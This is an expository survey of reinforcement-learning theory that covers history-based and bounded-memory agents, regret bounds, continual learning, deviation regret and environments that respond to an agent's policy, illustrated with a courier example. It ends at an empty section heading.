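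They prove that every agent fits this description, for infinitely many choices of basis that don't include the agent itself. This includes agents that don't seem to learn, such as a courier that always takes the river road. Suppose the basis contains one policy that takes the river road only on odd-numbered trips and another that takes it only on even-numbered trips. A learning rule that switches between them after every trip, starting with the first, produces this courier. The description is informative only when there is a reason to prefer a particular basis, such as the set of policies that a given neural network can represent. The function from histories to actions doesn't provide that reason, because it specifies only what the agent does.

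### Agents as machines

An agent with limited memory can't store an ever-growing history and reread it at every step. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) describes an agent that keeps only an agent state, like the summary $z$ that can replace the history in a POMDP. After every step, a fixed rule computes the new state from the old one, the latest action and observation, and any random number the algorithm uses. The agent chooses each action based only on this state.

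Every such machine determines a function from histories to action probabilities, but different machines can determine the same function. In the example with two turns at the slot machines, one machine could keep counts and apply Bayes' rule, while another could store a single bit and flip it when the risky slot machine fails. The two behave identically over two turns, but they would differ over four. After a success and then a failure, the one-bit machine has switched permanently to the safe slot machine. The counting machine estimates $p$ at 1/2 with two turns left, and it tries the risky slot machine again because the information is still worth having. The history function is enough to calculate an agent's return, but a designer who wants to know how much memory the agent needs, or what the same mechanism would do on a longer run, has to look at the machine.

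Dong and colleagues divide the agent state into three parts:

- The aleatoric state summarises the agent's current situation. In a deep Q-network that plays Atari games, it is the last few video frames.
- The epistemic state holds what the agent has learned about the environment, such as the weights of the network or a table of estimated values.
- The algorithmic state holds information unrelated to the environment, such as a clock reading or random numbers.

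This makes learning part of the agent again. The policy becomes stationary if the epistemic state stops changing and the policy depends only on the current situation.

The division is useful for language models too. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) train a model to operate a phone. They start from the history-based definitions because a screenshot shows only part of the phone's state, apps change on their own, and earlier tasks leave files and social media posts behind. Their software shortens or summarises the history into a prompt, which they call the agent state. In Dong and colleagues' terms, the prompt is only the aleatoric part, and the weights belong to the epistemic part. Training changes the weights, so a description that includes only the prompt leaves out most of what the agent learns.

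### One Markov process made of two halves

For a Q-learning courier, the epistemic state is its table of estimates, $Q$. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, the agent changes one entry:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

The step size $\alpha$ controls how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. Suppose $\alpha$ is constant, and the courier takes the road with the higher estimate 95 per cent of the time and the other road 5 per cent.

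The courier's location alone doesn't follow a Markov process. A courier at the depot will be at the shop on the next step with probability $0.95\times0.8+0.05\times0.2=0.77$ if the table favours the river road, but 0.23 if it favours the hill road. An observer who can't see the table would predict better by remembering earlier trips, because those trips shaped the table.

The table alone doesn't follow a Markov process either. The next entry to change depends on whether the courier is at the depot, the shop or the gate, and the table doesn't include the courier's location.

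Put the two together and the past becomes irrelevant. Given the current location and the current table, the probability of the next pair is

$$\Pr(s',Q'\mid s,Q)=\sum_a\pi_Q(a\mid s)\,P(s,a,s')\,\mathbf{1}\!\left[Q'=\text{update}(Q,s,a,s')\right],$$

where $\pi_Q$ is the policy that the table produces and the last factor is 1 if the update gives the table $Q'$ and 0 if it doesn't. These probabilities are the same at every step. The policy changes over time, but the rules for changing it don't. If $\alpha$ shrinks with the number of visits, the visit counts have to be part of the agent state, and a deep Q-network's state also has to include its store of past transitions.

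The agent and the environment are each Markov given the other's signals. The environment's next state depends only on its current state and the agent's action, and the agent's next table depends only on its current table and the result of that action. We call the environment an MDP but say a learning agent isn't Markov because we compare the environment's full state with only part of the agent's.

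We can use the combined process to answer questions about the learner that we can't answer with any stationary policy. For example, if the one-bit agent that abandons the risky machine after a single failure plays forever with $p=0.9$, it tries the risky machine ten times on average and then uses the safe one from then on. This behaviour was optimal when the agent had two turns and didn't know $p$, but over a long run it almost always ends with the wrong stationary policy.

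*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) uses the same mathematics to model the agent and the environment. It defines one model that predicts observations from actions, another that predicts actions from observations, and a third that predicts both from the joint history. Each model is the smallest one that predicts as well as the full history, so it merges any two histories that lead to the same predictions.

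The one-bit agent shows how far these models can differ. Predicting its actions takes two states, "no failure yet" and "has failed". Predicting the risky machine when $p$ is unknown takes one state for each pair of success and failure counts. Predicting the two together is simpler because the agent stops collecting evidence after one failure. The joint model needs one state for each number of successes without a failure, including zero, and one more for everything after a failure. A small agent can therefore make a complicated environment simpler to predict by never exploring most of it.

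### A service station with a reputation

Once the model includes the agent's internal state, a theorem can bound how well a particular learner does in an environment far more complicated than the learner. Dong and colleagues introduce their result with the example of a service station that handles one customer at a time. Each customer pays 1 dollar on arrival. Slow service is free and has a 50 per cent chance of finishing at each step, while fast service costs 0.50 dollars and always finishes in one step.

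Poor service hurts the station's reputation. If $W$ is the longest service time among the last 12 customers, a new customer arrives at a vacant station with probability

$$0.1+0.9\,e^{-10(W-1)}.$$

A new customer is certain to arrive if all 12 customers took one step, but the probability drops to about 0.10 if even one took two. The best policy is always to use fast service, which earns 0.50 dollars per step. Always using slow service earns about 0.09.

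Dong and colleagues compare their learner with simpler agents that start with slow service. One estimates the arrival rate and assumes it won't change. With so few customers, it calculates that fast service would earn about 0.05 dollars per step, a tenth of the true figure, so it stays with slow service. Another uses fast service for a small fraction of customers to see whether the average reward rises. The average falls because the agent pays for faster service but still has slow cases among its last 12 customers. Even if it used fast service half the time, all 12 would have had one-step service only about 3 per cent of the time. A more sophisticated version also measures how quickly the slope of the average reward changes, but it still chooses slow service.

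The agent designed by Dong and colleagues uses a form of Q-learning and observes only whether a customer is present. It adds a bonus to its estimate for any action it has rarely tried, always takes the action with the highest estimate, and plans further ahead as it gains experience. In simulations averaged over 200 runs, it eventually earned more than the other agents. Its greedy choice probably helps because, when fast service has the higher estimate, every customer gets it. The agent can then produce the long run of fast service that restores the station's reputation.

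The theorem bounds the agent's regret, here the difference between what it earns in $T$ steps and what a comparison policy would earn at its long-run average rate. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

$$\left(\sqrt{SA}+\tau\right)T^{4/5}+SA\,T^{1/5}+\tau^5+\Delta T.$$

$S$ is the number of aleatoric states and $A$ the number of actions. The averaging time $\tau$ measures how long it takes to judge the comparison policy from its rewards. The distortion $\Delta$ measures how much the agent loses by summarising its history. It is based on the largest difference in optimal value between histories the agent treats as the same situation.

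The number of environment states doesn't appear in the bound. All the terms except the last grow more slowly than $T$, so their share of the loss per step shrinks towards zero. If the best policy based on the agent's summary has a finite averaging time, the agent's long-run loss per step compared with the best possible policy is at most $4\Delta$. Dong and colleagues also show that in some environments any policy restricted to the summary must lose at least $\Delta$, so the guarantee is within a factor of four of the best possible one.

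The environment's complexity can still matter through $\Delta$ and $\tau$. If the agent summarizes a rich environment crudely, the distortion $\Delta$ may be large, and the bound then allows a large permanent loss. Traps are a problem for $\tau$, because its definition requires the comparison policy to approach the same average reward from every possible history. If one mistake could destroy the courier for good, no policy that normally earns a reward would meet this requirement, and the bound would give no useful guarantee.

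The constants are also enormous. Rewards in the theorem lie between 0 and 1, so regret is at most $T$ and a bound above $T$ is uninformative. With only two aleatoric states and two actions, the first term of the full bound is larger than $T$ until about $4\times10^{16}$ steps, which would take over a million years at a thousand steps per second. The service-station simulations used a different, tuned schedule because the agent improved very slowly with the one in the theorem. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds predict performance poorly, and value them mainly for showing which quantities matter.

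### The missing model of the agent

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) calls the focus on environments the first of the field's dogmas. It argues that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the MDP, but no standard model of an agent. A researcher asked for one might suggest Q-learning, but that is only one algorithm an agent could use, whereas an MDP covers a whole family of problems.

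Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan argue that this gap makes it hard to define even common categories, such as agents that use a model of the environment and agents that don't. It also makes it hard to study general questions about limited resources or the agent's boundary. They recommend looking for axioms and laws about agents, alongside existing work on environments.

Hutter's work had modelled the agent as a function from histories to actions for years before the complaint. This model seems to meet their request, but it allows any behaviour, so few interesting conclusions follow from it. The MDP is useful because it restricts what the next state can depend on, which makes the optimality theorem possible. A comparable model of the agent would need a restriction that most learners satisfy and that is strong enough to support theorems about them.

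The machine with a bounded internal state is a better candidate. Its restriction is realistic, and Dong and colleagues use it to prove a theorem about learning, though only for one carefully designed agent, not for every machine with the same amount of memory. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan say that several recent proposals agree on many points, so the complaint is now less about a lack of definitions than about which one researchers should adopt and what they can prove with it.

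In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025, revised 2026), Hamidi and Deacon look to biology for the missing theory of agents. They argue that an agent has no goal of its own if an engineer supplies its reward. An animal's rewards may come from its need to keep variables such as temperature within safe limits, and evolution may explain those limits. But evolution already requires organisms that survive and reproduce, so they conclude that a theory of agents has to explain how such systems can arise.

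Hamidi and Deacon propose starting with a hypothetical chemical system called an autogen. It combines reactions in which molecules help produce each other with a process in which molecules assemble into a container. Either process alone would soon use up the conditions it needs, but together they can sustain each other, because the reactions supply material for the container and the container keeps the reacting molecules together. If the container breaks, the reactions can rebuild it. They regard this self-repair as a minimal form of agency, since the system can succeed or fail at preserving itself without anyone assigning it a goal.

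Hamidi and Deacon's account answers a different question from the one about slot machines. It may help explain why a system has goals of its own, but it doesn't give an update rule or predict how quickly a Q-learner will improve. They say they haven't shown how the process they describe could produce learning in a brain, and that their account would be necessary but not sufficient for a theory of human agency. Someone who defines an agent as whatever selects the actions can accept their biology but doesn't need it to model a courier.

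### Calling a trained policy an agent

The choice of model also affects what people call a neural network after training. Turner (2023), in *Think carefully before calling RL policies “agents”*, objects to the usual practice of calling it an agent. Once training ends, the network and the procedure for sampling its outputs together define a policy. Researchers have to find out whether that policy plans ahead or pursues a goal. Turner compares calling it an agent before they know to a detective calling a suspect "criminal".

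Turner points out that researchers were already using the word this way by 1995, before modern deep learning, so the name is not evidence about what current training methods produce. Turner leans towards the view that reinforcement learning can turn a network's existing abilities into the pursuit of goals, but the evidence for this has to come from the networks themselves. The success of reinforcement learning in games and robotics, for example, is only weak evidence for it.

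In a review of the post, Kosoy agrees that the word can mislead but thinks Turner goes too far. Kosoy suggests two definitions of an agent. One requires it to learn a model of its environment, use the model to plan towards a goal, and carry out the plan. The other requires it to pursue a goal effectively in a wide range of unfamiliar environments. Both definitions fit a reinforcement-learning algorithm, including its training procedure, better than the policy it produces. A policy trained in one environment may be useless in another, but the algorithm could learn again there.

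The slot machines show why "policy" is not a fully neutral word either. "Always risky" and "try the risky machine and leave it after a failure" are both policies, because each is a fixed function of the history, but only the second learns. A neural network with fixed weights could follow the second policy if its input included the earlier results. Kosoy therefore says that whether the trained policy is itself an agent depends on whether it can do reinforcement learning within its context, meaning from the information in its current input.

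Turner focuses mainly on planning and goals, while Kosoy gives more weight to learning. A policy could have either without the other. A chess program with fixed weights can search many moves ahead without learning from its games, and the one-bit machine learns from a failure without planning. Reporting these properties separately is clearer than using the word "agent" for both.

### Reading a world model from behaviour

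Researchers can sometimes infer what a policy has learned without looking inside it. Planning computes a policy from a model of the environment and a goal, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a model and a policy. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study the remaining case, where the model is inferred from a policy and its goals.

Richens and colleagues model an environment with finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions. Every state is reachable from every other, and the agent sees the state. The agent receives goals such as "reach the shop, then return to the depot", and its policy may use the history as well as the goal. They assume that the agent's probability of achieving any goal with up to $n$ stages is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability. They don't assume that the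 agent plans or has any particular internal structure.

The proof uses goals that the agent can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. For example, an observer could ask the courier to make 100 trips by the river road and reach the shop either at most 70 times or more than 70 times. The courier's first action commits it to one of these options, and a competent courier should usually choose the likelier one. By varying the threshold, the observer can find where the courier's choice switches and use that point to estimate the probability that the river road leads to the shop. Repeating this for every transition gives the observer a complete model of the environment.

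If the true transition probability is $P$, the error of the estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For the river road, $P=0.8$. If the courier can handle goals with 101 stages and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most 0.06. With 11 stages, it is at most 0.19. Longer goals can also make up for a high failure rate. At $\delta=0.9$, a courier that can handle 1,001 stages still reveals the probability to within 0.06.

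The result doesn't apply to an agent that only has to bring about the right state on the next step. If a courier with this kind of goal takes the river road when asked to reach the shop, an observer can infer that the river road is at least as likely to lead there as the hill road, but not how likely either road is to lead there. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on one-step goals places no useful limits on the transition probabilities.

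They also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the procedure to work, though the test covered only one small environment.

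Richens and colleagues take the theorem to mean that building a general agent requires learning a model of the world. That conclusion is right if "contains a model" means that someone could recover the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. The theorem doesn't show that the agent stores those probabilities in a separate place or uses them to plan. A table of correct actions for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem too.

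An ordinary trained policy also doesn't usually provide enough information for the procedure. A courier trained only to maximise one reward might always take the river road, and it would behave the same way in any world where that road was better. The observer needs to see what the agent would do for many goals. Even then, the observer learns about the environment, not the update rule. A Q-learner and an agent that keeps counts could finish training with the same policy, and the procedure would recover the same model from both.

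## Agents that never stop learning

When we say that a Q-learner has finished training, we assume that learning has an end. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan call this assumption the second dogma of reinforcement learning. Researchers tend to treat learning as the search for a solution to a task. A Go program, for example, plays a vast number of games until it is good enough, and then it can stop learning.

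The dogma follows easily from the theorem that every finite MDP has an optimal stationary policy. Such a policy gives learning a fixed target, which for the courier is "always take the river road". An agent that has reached the target gains nothing by changing, so a good learning algorithm is one that provably reaches it.

But the theorem guarantees only that an optimal policy exists. To stop learning, the agent also has to be able to find that policy and store it, and the environment has to stay the same afterwards. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan want researchers to also study learning as adaptation, where the agent keeps improving and may never reach a final policy. They leave open how to evaluate such an agent when there is no optimal policy to compare it with.

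### Switching forever

Abel, Precup and colleagues informally define a continual reinforcement learning problem as one in which the best agents never stop learning. They make this precise by asking whether an agent's learning rule ever stops switching between the simpler agents in its basis.

Suppose the courier's river sometimes floods. After each round trip, the water has a 1 per cent chance of rising or falling, which swaps the odds on the two roads. The courier can't see the water level. Its basis contains two policies, "always river" and "always hill".

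A basis *generates* an agent $\lambda$ if some learning rule $\sigma$ reproduces the agent's behaviour after every history $h$ that can occur:

$$\lambda(h)=\sigma(h)(h)$$

Here $\sigma(h)$ is the base policy that the rule picks after $h$, and $\sigma(h)(h)$ is the action that policy takes next. The courier's two base policies generate every courier that never tosses a coin, because choosing a road is the same as choosing one of the two policies. One such courier switches roads after two locked gates in a row.

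An agent *sometimes reaches* the basis if there is at least one possible history after which it behaves like a single base policy $\lambda_B$ forever:

$$\lambda(hh')=\lambda_B(hh')\quad\text{for every possible continuation } h'$$

If there is no such history, the agent *never reaches* the basis. A courier that tries each road for 100 trips and then keeps the better one reaches the basis after trip 200. The courier that switches roads after two locked gates never reaches it, because it could always meet two more.

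An agent is a continual learning agent if the basis generates it and it never reaches the basis. A problem is a continual reinforcement-learning problem if all the best agents are continual learning agents.

The flooding river is a problem of this kind if agents are scored by their long-run average reward per trip, because an agent that could ever settle can't be among the best. A courier that settles on one road earns an average of 0.5 per trip from then on, since that road is the better choice half the time. The courier that switches after two locked gates earns about 0.74.

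The definition excludes any agent that might stop learning, even if the chance is small. Suppose a courier follows the two-gate rule, but would settle on the river road for good if its first ten trips all ended at the gate. The chance of that is below one in a thousand, but the courier still doesn't count as a continual learner.

Abel and colleagues tested a larger problem of the same kind. Their environment contained ten MDPs with the same states and actions but different dynamics and rewards. At each step, it had a 0.001 chance of switching to another MDP, and the agent couldn't see which was active. One Q-learner had a constant step size of 0.1, while the other's step size shrank to zero. Averaged over 250 runs, the learner with the constant step size earned more reward. Abel and colleagues call the result unsurprising, since the other learner eventually loses the ability to respond to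 a switch.

### The answer depends on the basis

Infinitely many bases generate an agent, and whether it ever stops learning can depend on which one is used. Relative to the basis of "always river" and "always hill", the courier that always uses the river road has stopped learning from the start. But relative to the earlier basis of one policy for odd-numbered trips and one for even-numbered trips, the same courier never stops learning.

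Whether a problem counts as continual reinforcement learning also depends on the choice of basis. Abel and colleagues prove that, apart from a special case, every continual reinforcement-learning problem stops being one under some other basis that generates the same agents. In the flooding example, adding one of the best switching couriers to the basis is enough to cause this. That courier is then a base policy, so it has reached the basis before its first trip.

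Abel and colleagues give two reasons to think this does not make the definition empty. They conjecture that any definition of learning or convergence must rest on an arbitrary reference point. They also argue that in practice the choice is much narrower than the theorem suggests. An engineer's choice of neural network supplies a natural basis, and the training method, such as gradient descent, supplies a natural learning rule.

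The second reason is the better one, but it doesn't settle every realistic case. Consider a recurrent network with frozen weights whose internal activity lets it switch roads after two locked gates. The network has stopped learning if each setting of the weights is a base policy, memory included, but it never stops if the base policies are the two roads. Both bases are natural. The first concerns whether the weights change, and the second concerns whether behaviour keeps responding to experience. A claim that a system "learns continually" is therefore useful only if it states the basis.

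Abel and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every agent, environment and basis, whether the agent ever reaches the basis.

### Agents smaller than their worlds

In a continual reinforcement-learning problem, none of the base policies can be optimal, so the basis must leave out something the best agents can do. The usual explanation is that the agent is too small.

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton call this idea the big world hypothesis. Amii (2023), an Alberta research institute, summarises a talk in which Javed argued that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the optimal policy even with unlimited data. Javed concluded that algorithms that need little compute and keep learning are promising in such worlds, and that methods designed for networks with more capacity than they need can fail there.

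A small agent may need to keep learning even if nothing in its world ever changes. Suppose the courier works in 100 districts in turn, making 1,000 trips in each before moving on. The hill road is always better in half the districts and the river road in the other half, with the usual odds of 0.8 and 0.2. A courier with room to store 100 preferences could learn them all, stop learning and earn 0.8 per trip.

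A smaller courier can remember only which road it is using and whether the last trip ended at the gate. If it commits to one road everywhere, it earns 0.5 per trip. If it follows the two-gate rule, it earns about 0.75, because it soon finds the better road in each new district. It forgets what it learned in the previous district, but doesn't need that knowledge until it returns there. Researchers call this kind of learning tracking, as opposed to converging.

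A small agent benefits from tracking only if the near future resembles the recent past more than it resembles the world as a whole. If the courier moved to a random district after every trip, its recent experience would not help it predict the next trip, and it would earn 0.5 with the two-gate rule, the same as with a fixed road.

In *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) claim only that limits on an agent's information can favour endless adaptation in a stationary environment. They add that such an agent's regret per step usually persists, while in more common settings it shrinks to zero as information accumulates. The small courier fits this pattern, since it earns about 0.05 less per trip than the larger one however long it works.

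The hypothesis assumes that the agent is small in many problems, but one can also derive this from the agent being part of the world.

### Environments that never repeat

Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the second dogma is hard to give up alone because other habits support it. They identify four foundations of the field and propose to replace them all:

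| Usual foundation | Replacement |
|---|---|
| The environment is an MDP | The environment is an arbitrary history process |
| Learning produces a lasting object, such as an optimal policy | Learning produces behaviour in response to experience |
| The score is the expected sum of rewards | The score is how well the agent did in the situations it met |
| Benchmarks restart in episodes | Benchmarks have no resets and no clear Markov state |

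A researcher who wants an optimal policy needs an environment that has one, which suggests modeling the environment as an MDP. Benchmarks that restart make it easy to estimate a policy's expected return, so a policy can seem like the natural product of learning.

A history process is an environment of the general kind in Hutter's framework. Bowling and Elelimy object to the assumptions that usually come with Markov models, above all that the agent can return to states it has visited before. A real agent's history never repeats, since even when the courier returns to the same depot, its history is one trip longer. They don't object to the Markov property itself, because the full history always forms a Markov state, and they say that POMDPs wouldn't solve the problem either.

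Without repetition, researchers can't estimate an expected return by restarting the environment and averaging the results. Even when the average exists, it can be misleading. Suppose each round of trading multiplies a courier's savings by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average over many couriers grows by 5 per cent a round. But one gain and one loss multiply the savings by 0.9, so over a long run a typical courier loses about 5 per cent a round. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* that the expected return is a poor objective in such cases if what matters is how a single deployed agent performs.

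If the environment can do anything, no agent can be guaranteed high reward. Bowling and Elelimy borrow a solution from research on slot-machine problems, where an algorithm can be guaranteed to do nearly as well as the single machine that turned out best, even when an adversary sets the payouts. The algorithm's performance is measured against what was possible in the run that happened.

### Deviation regret

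Their measure starts from a deviation $\phi$, a systematic change to the agent's policy. It could be "take the hill road whenever you would have taken the river road", or simply "always follow policy $\pi$". At each step of the actual run, deviation regret asks how much more the agent could expect over the next $m$ steps if it applied the deviation from that point on. It then averages the answers:

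$$\rho_T(\phi)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\phi(\sigma)}\!\left[\sum_{i=t}^{t+m-1}\gamma^{i-t}r_i\,\middle|\,h_{t-1}\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\!\left[\sum_{i=t}^{t+m-1}\gamma^{i-t}r_i\,\middle|\,h_{t-1}\right]\right)$$

The first expectation is for the agent's learning rule $\sigma$ with the deviation applied, and the second is for the unchanged rule. Both start from the agent's actual history $h_{t-1}$. An agent does well if $\rho_T(\phi)$ approaches zero or below for every deviation in some chosen set.

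A longer journal version, by Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025), adds an example with two states. Staying gives a reward of 2 per step in the first state and 1 in the second, and moving between them gives a reward of −10. The discount factor is 0.5. Suppose an agent starts in the first state, moves to the second to see what it is like, and then stays there forever.

We can compare the agent with the deviation "always stay", looking far enough ahead that the horizon doesn't matter. On the first step, staying would have been worth $2+1+0.5+\cdots=4$, while the agent's choice was worth $-10+0.5\times2=-9$, a difference of 13. On every later step, the agent is in the second state, where both it and the deviation stay, so the difference is zero. After 1,000 steps, the deviation regret is 0.013, and it keeps shrinking.

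Policy regret, an older measure, compares the agent with a copy that has followed the alternative policy from the beginning, so the two may be in different states. Here the copy has stayed in the first state, where it can expect 4 from each step onwards, while the agent can expect 2. Averaged in the same way, policy regret approaches 2 rather than 0.

Elelimy and colleagues think policy regret is too strict a standard. Before it moved, the agent could not have known that the second state was worse. In another environment, that state could have given a reward of 100 per step, and an agent that never moved would then have had a large policy regret. No agent can avoid policy regret in both environments. Once the agent is in the second state, going back is worth $-10+0.5\times4=-8$ and staying is worth 2, so it is right to stay.

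The result depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With a discount factor above 11/12, the later reward from going back would outweigh the initial loss, and the agent would have a lasting deviation regret for not going back.

### Objections to deviation regret

Bowling and Elelimy use importance sampling to estimate what the agent would have earned if it had deviated from its actual behavior. When the agent happens to take the actions it would have taken under the deviation, its reward is evidence about the deviation, and the estimator gives more weight to actions that the deviation makes more likely. This works if the agent's choices are random enough.

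The journal version proves that the estimate converges to the true deviation regret if the agent takes every action with at least some fixed probability at every step. This guarantee may be of little practical use over long horizons. If the smallest probability is 0.1 and the horizon is ten steps, a single stretch of experience can have a weight of ten billion, and estimates built from such weights can take extremely long to converge.

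A second objection is that deviation regret ignores the different situations the agent would have met if it had applied the deviation all along, as the two-state example shows. Bowling and Elelimy reply that the measure still has a clear meaning, since it tells us how much the agent would prefer to have used the deviation in the situations it did meet. They point out that some methods for learning about one policy while following another also ignore the situations that the other policy would have led to, and that in certain games, low deviation regret also implies low policy regret.

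They concede the third objection, that deviation regret can't rank agents. Two agents in the same environment may end up in different situations, so their scores don't measure the same thing. In the journal version, they argue that expected return has its own problem. Suppose an agent's first action decides whether it will play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always chooses rock, or Go against a strong player. An agent that picks the easy game by luck will get a higher return than a far better learner that picks Go. Deviation regret measures only how well each agent adapted to the game it got. This is a good reason to report deviation regret, but someone choosing between two agents still needs another measure.

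In the journal version, Elelimy and colleagues also consider a new objection, that agents could achieve low regret by going somewhere with nothing left to learn. They reply that the horizon can slowly grow during the run. In the two-state example without discounting, an agent that looks 20 steps ahead would expect a total reward of 28 from going back and 20 from staying, so it would have a reason to leave.

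This only works if the agent can leave the situation it has reached. If the courier drives into the river and never moves again, no later deviation would help it. Its deviation regret includes the loss from the fatal turn, but dividing by $T$ makes that loss vanish as $T$ grows. Elelimy and colleagues accept this on the grounds that such an agent is doing the best it can in its situation. But one of the main changes when researchers give up resets is that mistakes can be permanent, so they also need a measure that doesn't average those mistakes away.

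### A learner that should have stopped

To test the measure, Elelimy and colleagues took Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, and removed the resets. They trained ten agents for 50 million steps each with PPO, a popular policy-gradient algorithm. All ten learned for a while but then failed, and none was still learning after about 20 million steps.

The average reward shows that something went wrong, and deviation regret can show whether the agent had a better option. Elelimy and colleagues saved each network's weights at various points in training and used the saved policies as deviations. Once an agent had failed, switching to its best saved policy would almost always have earned more reward, so the network could represent a better policy and had done so earlier.

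This is good evidence that a standard algorithm can fail when it has to run indefinitely, but not that the task requires continual learning, because the deviation that beat the learner was a fixed set of weights. In this environment, the agent would have done better if it had stopped learning at the right moment.

### Systems already in use

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, make a practical case for continual learning. They note that in reinforcement learning's famous successes, from backgammon to AlphaGo, researchers trained a policy and then froze it for use. They argue that freezing the policy is a mistake in "measurable deployment", where the agent is too limited to find an optimal policy but still receives a trustworthy reward after its release.

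A frozen policy can fall behind for four reasons. The agent's own actions change its surroundings, as when a recommendation system alters its users' tastes. The world also changes on its own, the people in charge revise the goals, and situations come up that never appeared in training.

One of their examples is Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers release a model, collect users' responses and train on them, repeating the cycle every 1.5 to 2 hours. Trained this way, the system made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. These figures support training on users' responses, but they don't isolate the effect of doing it every two hours instead of, say, every month.

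The other commercial example is Lyft, whose system for matching drivers with riders began learning from live results in 2021. Each match moves a driver, which changes which matches are possible next. Lyft tested the system by alternating between policies during normal operation, a sound way to measure the effect of a change. Lyft credits the system with over $30 million in extra revenue a year.

Behdin and colleagues used a toy problem to compare a learner more directly with frozen copies of itself. They trained an agent to hold a pendulum upright in a single run of 250,000 steps, and every 30,000 steps they saved a copy that no longer learned. With an ordinary pendulum, the later copies did as well as the learner. When the joint gradually rusted, the copies got worse because they hadn't learned to push hard enough, while the learner adapted. The same trend appeared across 30 runs. This result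 confirms that continual learning helps when the dynamics drift, though the researchers built the drift into the problem.

Most companies retrain their models periodically. Behdin and colleagues accept that this can count as a continual learning rule, but they prefer the agent to decide when and how to update, because engineers may not know the best time or direction. Whether retraining counts as continual learning depends partly on where we draw the boundary between agent and environment. If the agent is only the network, an engineer who retrains it is replacing one fixed agent with another, but if the agent includes the company's whole training process, it has been learning continually.

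### Reasons to keep fixed policies and MDPs

An agent can finish learning some problems. Behdin and colleagues give the example of checkers, which researchers have solved, so a program that plays it perfectly has nothing more to learn. They also limit their argument to cases with a reliable reward. A home robot may rarely get feedback, and a failing sensor could lead it to learn the wrong behavior, a risk that freezing its policy avoids.

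Fixed policies also have a safety advantage, because engineers can test one thoroughly before release and know that it won't change afterwards. Behdin and colleagues reply that the world will change anyway, so a frozen policy can become unsafe too. That is true, so both options carry risks, but with a learner both the policy and the world can move away from the test conditions. They advise monitoring a learner constantly and keeping a fixed policy ready in case it misbehaves, so even a system that keeps learning may depend on a frozen policy.

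The case against MDPs is weaker than the case against frozen policies. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that researchers typically still use MDPs to model continual learning, and this is consistent. The flooding river is an ordinary MDP once the water level is part of the state. It keeps returning to the same states, but every best courier that can't see the water still has to keep switching. Learning can stop in an MDP only if the agent can represent the optimal policy and can either see the state or remember enough to make up for not seeing it.

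Researchers who keep the MDP can also keep using the mathematics developed for it. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (Rojas and Lee, 2025), for example, uses an MDP with an average-reward objective to study how an agent that never stops learning can take risk into account. Behdin and colleagues, who favour history processes, acknowledge that standard convergence proofs depend on the Markov property and that researchers have yet to work out which guarantees hold without it.

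The systems are also at an early stage. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) lists ten desirable properties for a continual learner with limited resources. Its authors know of no published test in which one agent had all ten.

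## Environments that respond to the agent's policy

Unlike the flooding river, some environments change because of how the agent behaves. Suppose a gatekeeper logs the courier's last ten trips and locks the gate more often on the road the courier has used most. A history-based model covers this environment because the log is part of the history. Adding the log to the state turns the problem into an ordinary MDP.

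A different gatekeeper has never watched the courier but has read its program, and so knows $\theta$, the number that sets its probability of taking the river road. Two couriers with different values of $\theta$ set out for the first time, and both happen to take the river road. Their histories and actions are identical, but their chances of finding the shop open differ because the gatekeeper prepared differently for each. Therefore, no function of the history and the action can describe this environment. For any fixed $\theta$ the courier still faces an MDP, but the MDP changes with $\theta$, and the optimality theorem applies only within a single MDP.

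### Newcomblike decision processes

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) models environments that respond to the agent's policy by adding the policy as an input to the transition and reward functions of an MDP. In the resulting Newcomblike decision process, the transition probabilities $T(s,a,\pi)$ and rewards $R(s,a,s',\pi)$ can depend on the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions as well as on the action it takes.

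The main example is a self-driving car. Suppose its makers let the car choose at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving probably performs better because it avoids accidents. The makers then sell thousands of careful cars. Drivers learn that these cars always give way and start cutting them off, which makes journeys slower and removes some of the safety benefit. The experiment correctly measured the effect of driving carefully when other drivers didn't expect it, but the makers needed to know the effect of a policy of always driving carefully.

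Recommendation systems have a similar problem. Someone may want to watch a cat video but skip it because they know that if they watch it, the system will recommend little else. The success of a recommendation therefore depends partly on the system's policy for future recommendations.

Bell and colleagues mostly assume that a small change in the policy changes the environment only slightly. They consider this realistic even when the environment has access to the agent's source code, because it may have to estimate the action probabilities by running the code many times. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) study environments that simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations. They argue that an agent would have to reflect on its own behaviour to do well in many of these environments.

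### Newcomb's problem as a learning problem

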